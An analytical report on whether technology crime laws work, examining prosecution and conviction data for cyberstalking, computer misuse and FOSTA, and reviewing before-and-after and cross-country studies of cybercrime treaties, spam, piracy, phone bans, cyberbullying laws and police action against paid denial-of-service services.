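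Among victims stalked only through technology who did not report to the police in 2019, 43 per cent thought the matter was not important enough, 39 per cent had dealt with it another way and 33 per cent thought the police could do nothing. Only 5 per cent said they were afraid of the offender. A new offence might change the minds of people who think online stalking is too minor to report. It is less likely to persuade those who doubt that the police can do anything. Among all stalking victims who did not report, the share with that doubt rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 33 per cent in 2019.

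Reporting may once have been more common. In the 2006 round of the survey, police learned of 37 per cent of stalking against men and 41 per cent against women, according to *Stalking Victimization in the United States*. The Bureau has since redesigned the survey, so changes to the questions may explain some or all of the difference.

### From a stalking report to a conviction

Officers do not always recognise stalking when a victim describes it. SPARC, an American centre that trains police and prosecutors on stalking, cites a study that found stalking in almost 300 of nearly 1,800 domestic violence cases from one city's police department. If officers treat such a case as an assault or a breach of a protective order, the stalking law appears to be used less than it could be, although the offender may still be punished.

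*A Focal Concerns Perspective on Prosecutorial Decision Making*, a study of partner stalking, summarises American research from 1998 to 2009 in which prosecutors charged between 12 and 24.2 per cent of stalkers and courts convicted between 12 and 41.7 per cent. Even after an arrest, prosecutors most often dropped the stalking charge or reduced it to a lesser one, such as trespassing.

Of technology-only victims, 22.7 per cent reported the stalking. If the charging rates apply to reported stalkers and the conviction rates to those charged, roughly 0.3 to 2.3 per cent of all stalkers would be convicted. That range includes the 0.8 per cent estimated for intimate image abuse in England and Wales. If the charging rates already cover unreported stalking, the range is 1.4 to 10 per cent. Both ranges rest on old studies that do not separate online from offline stalking, so they indicate only that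 most stalkers are not convicted.

The Home Office publishes outcomes for stalking and harassment in England and Wales as one group, again without separating online conduct. The charge rate rose from 4.1 per cent in the year to March 2025 to 4.5 per cent in the year to March 2026. Police closed 66.3 per cent of the offences because of evidential difficulties. The Home Office attributes 39.6 per cent to victims not supporting action, apparently as a share of all the offences. If so, in about 27 per cent of offences either the victim supported action but the evidence was insufficient, or police could not identify a suspect. The comparable figure for image offences was 25 per cent.

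Some of those charges were not for stalking. Among violent offences, the group that includes stalking and harassment, 23.7 per cent of charges were for a lesser offence than the one police had recorded, a much larger share than for sexual offences. The Home Office does not hold central data on which lesser offence prosecutors chose, so nobody can tell from these figures how often a stalking report ends in a stalking charge.

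### Federal cyberstalking cases

Federal prosecutors bring few cyberstalking cases. *Cyberstalking* (Adamson, Brothers and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND, reports 412 cases filed from 2010 to 2020, about 37 a year, with a peak of 80 in 2019. That year there was one federal case for roughly every 11,700 victims on the Bureau's narrow estimate. The federal offence can therefore have reached only a tiny share of offenders directly. The ratio does not measure an offender's overall risk of prosecution, because most American stalking cases go to state courts.

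*Cyberstalking* (Romanosky and Ligor, 2025), the dataset behind the RAND study, describes a search of federal court data for every case under the domestic violence and stalking provisions, which produced 564 possible cases. The researchers then read the court filings, usually the complaint or the indictment, and found that 152 of the cases concerned offline stalking or domestic violence. The number of cases filed under a statute is therefore a poor measure of how often prosecutors use it against online conduct.

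Counting only the main charge creates the opposite error. ThinkProgress' *Department of Justice fails to prosecute online stalking and abuse* reports figures that the Justice Department released to a news site and a member of Congress, which show three cyberstalking cases in each of 2012 and 2013 and 19 in 2016. Those figures leave out cases in which cyberstalking was not the first charge in the indictment. The court data RAND used list up to five charges per case, which probably explains much of the difference.

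TRAC, a centre at Syracuse University that obtains government enforcement records, counted 40 prosecutions and 34 convictions under the federal stalking section in the first six months of the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 80 prosecutions, the same as RAND's peak for 2019, although TRAC's count includes offline stalking. Dividing the convictions by the prosecutions would not give a conviction rate, because many of the people convicted in a given half-year were charged earlier.

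### Computer misuse in the federal courts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much older than the image offences, so its records cover decades. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Criminal Defendants Filed, by Offense* classifies each defendant by the most serious offence charged. Computer fraud was that offence for 30 defendants in 1995, 115 in 2005, 95 in 2010, 73 in 2015, 44 in 2020 and 88 in 2025. Between 2005 and 2020 the number fell by 62 per cent, while the number of all fraud defendants fell by 45 per cent. Hacking itself is unlikely to have fallen over those years, because far more of commerce and private life moved online.

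The doubling since 2020 happened even though the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break the Act by using it for a bad purpose. Prosecutors' priorities and budgets seem to affect the number of cases more than the reach of the statute does. However, the courts' table gives figures only for selected years, and the year to September 2020 included the first months of the pandemic.

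Counts of computer cases for the same twelve months differ more than fourfold.

| Defendants charged in the year to September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Computer fraud was the most serious offence charged (U.S. Courts) | 88 |
| Prosecutors gave computer fraud as the main subject of the case | 409 |
| Prosecutors gave computer fraud as any subject of the case | 489 |

The two larger numbers come from the Executive Office for United States Attorneys' *United States Attorneys' Annual Statistical Report*, in which federal prosecutors label cases by subject. Someone who breaks into a company's network and steals money may appear in the courts' table under wire fraud, which has a longer maximum sentence, and in the prosecutors' table under computer fraud. Official numbers can therefore support a claim that the Act is hardly used or that it is heavily used. Even the largest number is small. Federal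 prosecutors filed 63,954 cases that year, and computer fraud was the main subject of 203 of them, or about one in 315.

Once prosecutors have charged someone, conviction is likely. Of the 204 computer fraud defendants whose cases ended that year, 172 were convicted, one was acquitted and 31 had their charges dismissed. That is a dismissal rate of 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for all federal defendants and 8.5 per cent for white-collar defendants, though with so few dismissals a single large case could account for much of the difference. Most offenders avoid conviction earlier, when prosecutors decide which cases to take up. The Justice Department classes computer fraud as white-collar crime, and TRAC's research found that federal prosecutors take up a much smaller share of the white-collar cases investigators refer to them than they do for most other crimes.

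Convictions may be increasing. In TRAC's *White Collar Crime Convictions for May 2026*, the Act was the lead charge in nine convictions that month, ranking joint fifth among white-collar charges, up from nineteenth a year earlier. Nine convictions in one month is too few to establish a trend.

*Cybercrime Litigation*, a law review article that examined civil and criminal pleadings under the Act, found that the most common criminal case involved a low-level government employee who misused data. Most civil claims came from ordinary employment and business disputes. An employer can usually tell which employee looked up a record, because the person logged in under their own name, while a skilled outside intruder leaves much less evidence. Prosecutions under a computer misuse law can therefore increase without addressing the attacks that do the most damage. The *Van Buren* decision has since excluded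 some of those employee cases from the Act, so the mix of cases may have changed.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harder to assess at present because its offences have no official charge rate for the year to March 2026. The City of London Police collects these offences centrally, so local forces do not include them in their ordinary crime figures. The Home Office usually publishes a chapter on how the cases end, but it left the chapter out for that year. It had let the City of London Police suspend its data during the move to Report Fraud, the service that replaced the old reporting system in December 2025.

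### FOSTA, an offence for website operators

In April 2018 Congress enacted the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Unlike most earlier technology offences, which were aimed at the person who hacks, stalks or uploads, FOSTA was aimed at people who run websites. Section 3 makes it a federal crime to own, manage or operate an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Sex trafficking means causing adults to sell sex by force, fraud or coercion, or causing children to sell sex by any means.

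Congress also asked the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, to find out whether victims were receiving compensation under the new law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021, nearly three years after enactment, federal prosecutors had used the new offence once, in a case filed in June 2020. No court had ordered the defendant to compensate victims. One person had sued for damages under section 3 and several other laws, but the court dismissed the suit. The count of criminal cases is reliable because the auditors checked their legal search against federal prosecutors' case management system.

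Justice Department officials told the auditors that they had rarely used FOSTA's new offence because the law was new and older statutes had worked well. The department's cases support the second explanation. From 2014 to 2020 it brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms in the online market for commercial sex, and all but one were brought without the new offence. Prosecutors obtained the first federal conviction of a website operator for facilitating prostitution in a case linked to the seizure of myredbook.com in 2014. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site in the market, on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law.

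The market then broke up as many operators moved their platforms abroad and buyers and sellers spread out over other sites. Investigators found it harder to gather tips and evidence, because operators were overseas, payment systems had become more complex and more of the trade had moved to social media. This looks like displacement, but GAO attributes it to the seizure and the new law together. The two came within a week of each other, so nobody can tell from these records how much of the disruption the law caused.

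Defenders of FOSTA can argue that one federal case under section 3 in three years does not show the law was useless. Some operators may close a site or leave the country for fear of a 25-year sentence, so the law could have a strong deterrent effect with few prosecutions. The Act also narrowed the legal protection that American websites have for what their users post, which exposed some of them to state prosecutions and to lawsuits by trafficking victims. A count of federal cases excludes these effects. Three years is also not long for a complex federal investigation.

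These answers are reasonable but incomplete. A site that moves abroad and keeps running still does harm, and in November 2020 the auditors could still examine 27 platforms in the market. The case counts cannot show whether fewer people were being trafficked. Counting advertisements would not show this either, because officials told the auditors that advertisements rarely if ever reveal that someone is being trafficked.

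### Why prosecutors leave an offence unused

Prosecutors may leave an offence unused because older law already covers the conduct, because they cannot reach the suspects, or because police lack the time and skill to build cases. The remedy depends on the reason, but the number of prosecutions looks the same in all three cases.

Low use of a new offence may do no harm if older law covers the conduct, though the offence then adds little. FOSTA is the clearest example. American computer crime is another likely one, since the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) notes that federal prosecutors can charge it under a number of statutes. Counting cases under every relevant statute, as the auditors did for websites, would test this explanation. The Justice Department also told ThinkProgress that prosecutors could use other laws against cyberstalking, but it supplied no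 figures, so this could equally be an excuse. Citron, who has argued for strong enforcement against online abuse, told ThinkProgress that she did not believe the department and wanted to know which statutes it meant.

Some suspects cannot be arrested because they live abroad or because nobody knows who they are. The Justice Department's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* records that in April 2024 the department announced charges against four Iranian nationals over a hacking campaign against more than a dozen American companies and two government departments. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran. In the same month a court sentenced Shakeeb Ahmed, a former security engineer, to three years in prison for hacking two cryptocurrency exchanges and stealing more than $12 million. American law covered both cases, but the authorities could arrest only Ahmed. A longer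 maximum sentence would have made no difference to the four in Iran, although charges can still make it risky for them to travel.

Stalking victims often cannot name a suspect either. In the Bureau's 2019 survey, 26 per cent of people whose stalker used only technology did not know their relationship to the stalker, compared with 6 per cent of those whose stalker used both technology and traditional means. Another 19 per cent of the technology-only group said the stalker was a stranger. But 54 per cent knew the person, so anonymity cannot explain most of the cases that never reach court.

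Adamson and colleagues found that police lacked resources and training for cyberstalking cases and struggled to tie online evidence to a particular person. These problems are connected, because linking an anonymous account to a suspect usually means getting records from a platform, then from an internet provider, and then examining the suspect's devices. Each step takes time from an officer who knows what to ask for. More staff would not help much against a hacker in a country that refuses to cooperate, but they could help in the many stalking cases where the victim already knows who is responsible and the police only need to prove it.

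## Studies comparing harm before and after a law, or between places

To find out whether a law reduced harm, researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on people reporting it to the police. They have such measures for denial-of-service attacks, spam, music piracy and road deaths, so studies of laws on those subjects come closest to testing the effect of a new technology law. Several of these laws are regulations backed by fines rather than criminal offences, but lawmakers expect them to work in much the same way.

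### Comparing changes instead of totals

The simplest design is an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend past the date of the law and measures how far the real figures depart from it. Its weakness is that anything else that happened around the same date looks like an effect of the law. Difference-in-differences reduces this problem by adding a place that did not change its law:

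*effect = (after − before, with the law) − (after − before, without the law)*

If the number of victims falls from 20 to 16 per 1,000 people in one state after a new law, and from 18 to 17 in a neighbouring state without the law, the estimated effect is −4 − (−1) = −3, or three fewer victims per 1,000. This estimate assumes that without the law both states would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two states followed similar trends before the law. They often also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a place or year in which no law changed and should give a result close to zero.

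The method fails if offending moves from one place to the other. For example, a law that prevents nothing might push offending across the border, so that the first state falls from 20 to 17 victims per 1,000 people and its neighbour, with the same population, rises from 18 to 21. The calculation would give six fewer victims per 1,000, although the total has not changed. This is a serious problem for studies of cybercrime laws, because online offenders can choose a victim in another country as easily as one at home.

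### Fewer attacks, or attacks elsewhere

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, examined how denial-of-service attacks changed as countries brought the Budapest Convention into force. In a sample of attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, they measured the number of attacked addresses relative to the number of internet-connected computers in each country. Countries joined at different times, so they could compare members with non-members on the same day. They allowed for fixed differences between countries, events that affected every country on the same day, each country's own trend, and measures such as national income, unemployment and corruption.

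Hui and his colleagues found that enforcing the Convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent. According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui works, this meant about 96 fewer attacked computers per country per day, and the reduction was up to 68.7 per cent for countries that enforced the whole treaty. Twelve of the 23 enforcing countries had made reservations, which are formal statements that a state will not apply part of a treaty. Attacks did not fall in countries that opted out of international cooperation, and countries that refused to preserve stored data for foreign investigators tended to have more attacks.

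That pattern suggests that the Convention's powers matter more than its list of crimes. The posts that Hui and colleagues collected from a hacker forum fit this reading. Some users advised routing attacks through a country whose police would not hand over records, and others compared national penalties. But many users were sure that nobody ever gets caught, and a selection of posts cannot show which view was more common.

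The reduction in attacks on member countries did not appear until 2006. In 2004 enforcing countries suffered about 28 per cent more attacks than the model would otherwise predict, and in 2005 there was no detectable difference. They then suffered about 23 per cent fewer in 2006 and 34 per cent fewer in 2008. In a separate difference-in-differences test, Hui and colleagues compared countries that began enforcement in 2006 with countries that never did, using the two years on either side, and estimated a 44 per cent reduction. The estimates fairly consistently show a reduction from 2006 onwards, but its size depends a great deal on which countries and years are compared.

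A slow build-up could mean that police forces needed time to learn to work together. It could also mean that the countries that joined were improving their network security faster than the others, which the statistical controls may not fully capture. The sample covers only attacks that hid their origin behind randomly forged addresses, so an attacker who switched to another technique would appear to have stopped.

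Displacement is the more serious problem. Hui and colleagues measured attacks by the location of the victims, not the attackers, and found that attacks on non-enforcing countries rose. Part of the estimated benefit is therefore probably harm that moved to other countries. A government deciding whether to join has good reason to care about attacks on its own country, but the result does not show that attacks fell worldwide, or by how much.

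The study is less informative about ordinary national offences. Forty-six of the 106 countries introduced cybercrime legislation between 2004 and 2008 without ratifying the Convention, and another 20 introduced legislation and ratified it. In most of the models, countries with more domestic laws had fewer attacks, but in the comparison built around 2006 the association was too weak to distinguish from zero.

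Researchers can rarely see where displaced activity goes. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracks it using browsing records from about 550,000 American devices whose owners had agreed to install tracking software. The paper studies the laws, passed by 25 states since 2023, that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages or face fines. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of those states, while its two biggest competitors ignored the laws. The study followed browsing in each blocked state from sixteen weeks before the block to eight weeks after it, and compared the change with that in states where Pornhub was still available.

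| What became of every 100 hours previously spent on the 25 largest adult sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that had never complied | 50 |
| Continued on complying sites, mostly through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises the user's location | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, while time on all adult sites together fell by 8 per cent. Measuring only Pornhub would have made the laws look several times more effective than they were. Search data would also mislead, because Google assigns searches to a state by internet address, so a person using a VPN appears to be outside the state.

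Desktop computers make up 87 per cent of the panel, although most people watch pornography on phones, and the software does not record private browsing. The panel also contains no minors, whom the laws are meant to protect. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. Adults under 25 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, but households with children cut back more than households without. Users faced no penalty for getting around the block, because the penalties fell on the websites. People who share illegal images can be punished themselves, so they might react more strongly.

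Even so, the result provides a measurement that is missing for FOSTA, where auditors could not count the people who moved to foreign websites. Four fifths of the use that these laws affected continued. Pornhub's parent company is Canadian, and the owner of the two big sites that ignored the laws is Czech.

### Having a law and enforcing it

Researchers can easily measure spam by posting an email address as bait and counting the messages it receives. The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004, lets businesses send unsolicited advertising, but they must describe it honestly, give a real postal address and stop when a recipient asks them to. Most penalties are fines, with prison possible for aggravated violations.

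Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analysed 2,071,965 spam emails sent between February 1998 and December 2008. He used an interrupted time series of monthly data to look for a change at the start of 2004, when the Act took effect. He found no change in the volume of spam or in the share that appeared to come from the United States. Spammers also did not become more likely to offer a way to unsubscribe or to give a postal address. The share of emails with an accurate subject line was about 81 per cent before the Act and fell by roughly nine percentage points, though the decline had begun in 2002.

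These figures are too imprecise to show that the Act had no effect. The standard error on the change in spam volume implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 55 per cent to a rise of nearly 70 per cent, so the test could easily have missed a large reduction. The series is noisy partly because spam was growing quickly, and partly because the owner of the bait addresses changed a setting in 2006 and collected many duplicates for three months. Kigerl also had no comparison country, so he could not tell whether spam would have grown faster without the Act. The Act also allowed spammers who followed its rules to send as much as before.

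Kigerl's second analysis, *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), used 5.5 million messages from March 1998 to November 2013 and replaced the single date with monthly counts of enforcement taken from news reports. It found that months with more trials and convictions were followed by months with less spam, while fines made no difference. More total days of detention were associated with less spam, but a larger number of detentions was associated with more. For the same total number of days, more detentions mean shorter ones, and Kigerl suggests that news of short detentions emboldens other spammers because the punishment looks trivial.

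The two analyses can both be right. If each conviction cut the following month's spam by 10 per cent, and convictions occurred in one month out of ten, the law would reduce spam by 1 per cent on average, which is too little for a before-and-after comparison to detect in such a noisy series. The first analysis estimates the effect of the law as the authorities used it, and Kigerl says that they hardly used it, while the second estimates its effect when they did use it.

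The second design has its own problems, because enforcement is not random. Prosecutors choose when to act, and newspapers choose which cases to report. Spam may also fall after a trial begins because the defendant, who may have been sending millions of messages, has stopped. That would be incapacitation, or something close to it, rather than deterrence of others. Kigerl tested several kinds of enforcement, so one surprising result could be due to chance. His explanation of the detention result is also hard to reconcile with Nagin's conclusion that short sentences can deter.

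Sweden is a cleaner example of a law that had an effect before anyone enforced it. From 1 April 2009, copyright holders could ask a court to make an internet provider identify the customer behind an address used for illegal file sharing. In Becker's terms, the reform changed the probability of punishment, not its severity. Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which made no such change at the time. They used total internet traffic to measure piracy, reasoning that the law gave people no incentive to cut back on other internet use.

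Swedish traffic dropped by 40 per cent overnight. Compared with traffic in the two neighbours, it was 22.5 per cent lower in the first three months and 14.3 per cent lower in the next three. By the last quarter of 2009 the difference was 1.5 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. In a placebo test that treated Norway as if it had passed the law, there was almost no effect. Adermon and Liang assumed from German data that about half of all traffic was file sharing. If so, the average fall of 18 per cent over six months means piracy fell by more than a third.

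No one was caught under the law during those months. Courts had not yet forced a provider to hand over any customer's name, because every case had gone to appeal, and three providers had announced that they would destroy the logs that could identify customers. File sharers who had overestimated the risk had time to learn that they were still safe. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), the published version of the study, estimates that traffic fell by 16 per cent and music sales rose by 36 per cent in the first six months, and attributes the disappearance of both effects to weak enforcement.

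That explanation is plausible, but there are others. Spotify and other legal streaming services were growing at the time and also produced traffic, so piracy may have stayed somewhat lower while total traffic recovered. In the 2010 estimates, Swedish digital music sales kept rising relative to those in the neighbouring countries through the last quarter, which supports this possibility. The trial of the men who ran The Pirate Bay, the Swedish file-sharing site, also ended in convictions on 17 April, so some of the initial fear may have come from the trial. With one reform and three countries, it would also be hard to tell whether Sweden had an unusual year.

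### Road deaths and phone bans

Officials count road deaths whether or not the police stop drivers for using a phone. American states have banned different uses of phones at different times since 2001, which allows many comparisons. *Bans on Cellphone Use While Driving and Traffic Fatalities* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) covers 616,289 people killed in passenger vehicle crashes from 1999 to 2016, of whom 344,003 were drivers. It compares deaths in the same state in quarters with and without each kind of ban, allowing for national trends, seat belt and drink-driving laws, speed limits, petrol prices and other influences on crashes.

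Bans on nearly all handheld use were associated with a 7 per cent lower death rate among drivers (95 per cent range 3 to 10 per cent). Bans on calling alone, texting alone, or calling and texting together had no detectable effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complete ban is clearer to drivers and easier to enforce. Under such a ban, an officer who sees a phone in a driver's hand does not have to establish what the driver was doing with it. Sales and Magaldi make the same argument about image offences, and the lower driver death rate gives it some support.

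But deaths of passengers, pedestrians and other people did not fall, and some of them should have survived too if the bans prevented crashes. Total deaths were 2 per cent lower, which could be chance. Only four states still had no ban by the end of the period, so the later comparisons depend heavily on a few states.

Findings on phone bans also depend heavily on the method. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Flaherty and colleagues found reductions of up to 29 per cent among teenage drivers, but that analysis did not adjust for the calendar year. Deaths were falling nationally while bans were spreading, so the estimate included a decline that would have happened anyway. The *Review of distracted driving law studies* (2021) reports that all but two of the studies it covers found at least one statistically significant reduction in crashes or insurance claims. A researcher who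 tests several kinds of ban on several groups of drivers will often find a significant reduction by chance, so this is weak evidence that bans work.

Studies disagree on whether the benefit lasts. Abouk and Adams, in *Texting bans and fatal accidents on roadways*, found that texting bans moderately reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes in which the driver was alone, the kind distraction is most likely to cause. The bans had this effect only if they covered all drivers and police could stop a car for texting alone. Within a few months these crashes had returned almost to their old level, and Abouk and Adams think drivers had reacted to the announcement of the ban. Zhu and colleagues found practically the same effect for bans in their first year and bans more than two years old. The studies may disagree because they covered different laws. Abouk and Adams used data from 2007 to 2010, according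 to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, where both worked, and most complete handheld bans came later. Texting bans alone did not reduce deaths in Zhu's longer period either.

Arizona, one of the four states without a ban in Zhu's data, prohibited holding a phone at the wheel in 2019. Police could only give warnings until January 2021, when they could start issuing citations. *Evaluation of Arizona’s statewide handheld cellphone ban* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) compared drivers there with drivers in Nevada, using data from phone apps that record how people drive. By 2024 the share of driving time spent on handheld calls had fallen by 26 per cent, but other handling of the phone, such as scrolling, had increased. Reagan and Cicchino note that this increase is consistent with a decline in enforcement, as state troopers wrote fewer citations each year from 2021 to 2024.

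Drivers who want to talk can easily switch to a hands-free call, but those who want to scroll have no legal alternative except waiting. The same law therefore changed calling habits for years but had almost no effect on scrolling. Small differences in a law's wording may also matter. Rear-end crashes fell in Oregon and Washington after both states banned holding a phone even at a red light, but Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that California's ban brought no comparable improvement.

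### Intimate image and cyberstalking laws

No one seems to have published a comparable study of an intimate image or cyberstalking law. Research on these laws mostly examines their wording. Sales and Magaldi call their study an evaluation, but they evaluate the wording. *Revenge Porn*, a systematic content analysis of the American state statutes, also compares the laws' wording, not the number of victims.

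The closest studies are of cyberbullying among American teenagers. Most state cyberbullying laws require schools to adopt rules, and only 18 states had attached criminal penalties by 2016. *The Impact of Cyberbullying Laws on Student Cyberbullying By Sexual Minority Status* (Baidoo, Alvarez and Hawkins, 2026) uses survey answers from 911,086 students in 44 states between 2011 and 2021, when about 15 per cent of students said they had been bullied online. Students in states with a cyberbullying provision were one percentage point less likely to report this, and two points less likely if the law also covered behaviour outside school. Nearly all of the difference was among sexual minority students, whose rate was ten points lower under the broader laws. By 2021 only two of the 44 states had neither provision, so few were left for comparison.

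An earlier study, *Youth Response to State Cyberbullying Laws* (Dasgupta, 2016), found the opposite. After a state adopted a law, its students became 12 per cent more likely to say they had been bullied at school and 11 per cent more likely to say someone had threatened them with a weapon there. The increase was larger where the law carried criminal penalties. The study measured violence at school because the national survey did not ask about electronic bullying until 2011, after most states had adopted laws.

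He leans towards the view that the laws made victims more willing to speak up, because students' grades improved and they reported no more sadness or suicidal thoughts. But he accepts that violence may have increased. His result matters for image abuse because surveys avoid only part of the reporting problem that distorts police figures. A law that teaches people to call something abuse can change how they answer a question about abuse, even anonymously, so a survey should describe the act ("someone shared a naked picture of you without your agreement") and avoid the label.

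Some studies measure deaths, because death counts do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors among Teenagers* links state anti-bullying laws to a suicide rate 13 to 16 per cent lower among girls aged 14 to 18. Bansal, of the University of California, Riverside, compared American states as they abolished the rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and found that about five more wives were killed per state each year afterwards, an increase of 27 per cent. A heavier penalty for rape may give some offenders a reason to kill the only witness. The finding does not justify keeping such exemptions, but it suggests that a new offence can increase harm. Image abuse and cyberstalking rarely end in death, so researchers cannot use the same measure for them.

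The timing and reach of these laws also make their effects hard to measure. Most American states made intimate image abuse a crime within a few years of 2013, which soon left few states without a law for comparison. No regular survey had measured the abuse beforehand, so there was no baseline. The statutes also differ so much that their average effect might describe none of them. England and Wales changed the law everywhere on the same day, leaving no region for comparison. Images cross state lines, so a strong law in one state may protect people in another, or fail because the offender lives elsewhere. The American stalking laws are older than the national surveys that could have measured their effect.

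### How many people a survey would need

Even with a baseline, the survey would have to be large. Suppose that 2 per cent of people are victims in a year and that a law cuts this by a fifth, to 1.6 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the power of the test) and accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing a change that did not happen. For two separate samples of equal size, the number of respondents needed in each is:

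*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

*p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of people who were victims before and after the law, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. If *p₁* is 0.02 and *p₂* is 0.016, the bracket is about 0.0353 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so each wave of the survey needs about 17,300 people. The size of the change affects this number most, because the formula squares it.

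| Share of people who are victims in a year | Respondents in each wave |
|---|---|
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Falls from 2% to 1.6% | 17,300 |
| Falls from 2% to 1.8% | 73,100 |
| Falls from 10% to 8% | 3,200 |

The 2016 American telephone survey of image abuse had 3,002 respondents. A repeat of the same size would reliably detect a fall from 2 per cent only if the new figure were about 1.1 per cent or lower, and few laws of any kind reduce an offence by almost half.

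These numbers are for a simple before-and-after comparison. Adding a place without the law means estimating four shares instead of two, and detecting the same fall then takes about 36,500 people per wave in each place, or about 146,000 interviews in all. If the law varies by state, the number of states matters too, because a recession or a scandal in one state affects everyone interviewed there.

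If abuse is several times more common among young adults than in the whole population, as in the last row of the table, a survey of young adults alone could detect the same proportional fall with far fewer interviews, although it would miss any effect on older victims.

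## Police action against paid denial-of-service attacks

Researchers can use machines to count denial-of-service attacks whether or not anyone reports them, so they do not need a survey. Many attacks come from booters, websites that sell attacks to people who lack the skill to carry them out. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Most customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game, though teenagers have also used booters to disrupt online exams at school.

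Booters are also a good test of enforcement because selling or buying an attack was already a crime in most countries when police began to act against the market. Any effect researchers find therefore comes from enforcing an existing offence rather than creating a new one. Police also acted in bursts on known dates, so researchers can compare the weeks before and after each operation.

### Counting attacks without victims' reports

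Many booter attacks work by reflection. The attacker sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends its much larger reply to the victim. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs about 100 honeypots, machines that imitate these servers. When a booter tries to use a honeypot, the honeypot records the victim's address. The researchers count an attack once a honeypot has received more than five packets for the same victim address, and they treat the attack as over after fifteen minutes without another packet.

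The honeypots do not record attacks sent straight to the victim from hijacked computers, and they miss some reflection attacks too. Leaked logs from three large booters suggest that between 72 and 91 per cent of their attacks used reflection. For one of the three, Webstresser, the honeypots recorded 97 per cent of the attacks that used three common reflection methods but only a third of all its probable reflection attacks, mainly because they missed most of those that used one other method. The honeypot data also contain no reliable measure of how powerful each attack was.

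*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) checked the honeypot data against the running totals of attacks that booters display on their own websites to impress customers. Owners could invent these figures, so the researchers excluded one site whose totals were regularly multiples of 1,000. They found that totals from the largest of the others varied as real counts do. The two sources are only moderately correlated (0.47), but both drop sharply at the same times.

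### How to read an interrupted time series

From June 2016 to April 2019, reflected attacks grew by about 1 per cent a week, or roughly 68 per cent a year, and they rose and fell with school holidays. An interrupted time series of these attacks therefore has to allow for both the trend and the seasons. In simplified form, Collier and colleagues fitted this model:

*log(expected attacks in a week) = a + b × week number + month effect + c × D*

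*D* is 1 in the weeks when an event is supposed to have had an effect and 0 in all other weeks, so *c* captures how far attacks departed from the expected level. Because the model works in logarithms, *c* needs converting into a percentage:

*percentage change = (e^c − 1) × 100*

In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 domain names. In a statistical model, weekly attacks were about 32 per cent lower than expected without the operation (coefficient −0.393; 95 per cent range 27 to 37 per cent). The reduction lasted ten weeks.

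The last column of the table shows the size of each drop multiplied by its length, which gives the number of normal weeks' worth of attacks that did not happen.

| Event | Coefficient | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −0.360 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −0.275 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
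| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | −0.238 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | −0.516 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | −0.393 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Even if each of the five events caused the entire drop in attacks associated with it, together they prevented about twelve weeks' worth of attacks in almost three years, or around 8 per cent.

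Police action may not have caused all of the fall in attacks. Collier and his colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the fitted line, added a term for each to their model, and then matched those periods to events in the news. Their timeline lists twelve events, such as arrests, seizures and sentencings, and five of them coincide with a drop. Searching in this order makes the link between drops and events look more certain than it is, because some event is likely to have happened near any drop.

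Some of the reduction the model attributes to the events could be seasonal. Each of the three Christmases in the series falls inside one of the five periods in the table, so the model had no ordinary Christmas for comparison.

Differences between countries are better evidence that the operations had an effect. After the FBI's operation, attacks on American addresses were 49 per cent below the expected level, while attacks on France hardly changed. France has its own large French-language booter market, which news of the operation may have affected less. A seasonal lull or a fault in the honeypots would probably have affected both countries.

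### Seizures, sentences and a closed forum

The FBI's operation immediately took seven booters offline, including two of the three market leaders. The third eventually held about 60 per cent of the market. The attack totals that booters reported on their own websites fell sharply and started to grow again only in March 2019, when one of the closed sites returned under a similar name. After that, the booters' totals kept growing while the reflected attacks recorded by honeypots stayed flat. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send traffic directly to the victim. If so, honeypot data alone would overstate how long the operation reduced attacks.

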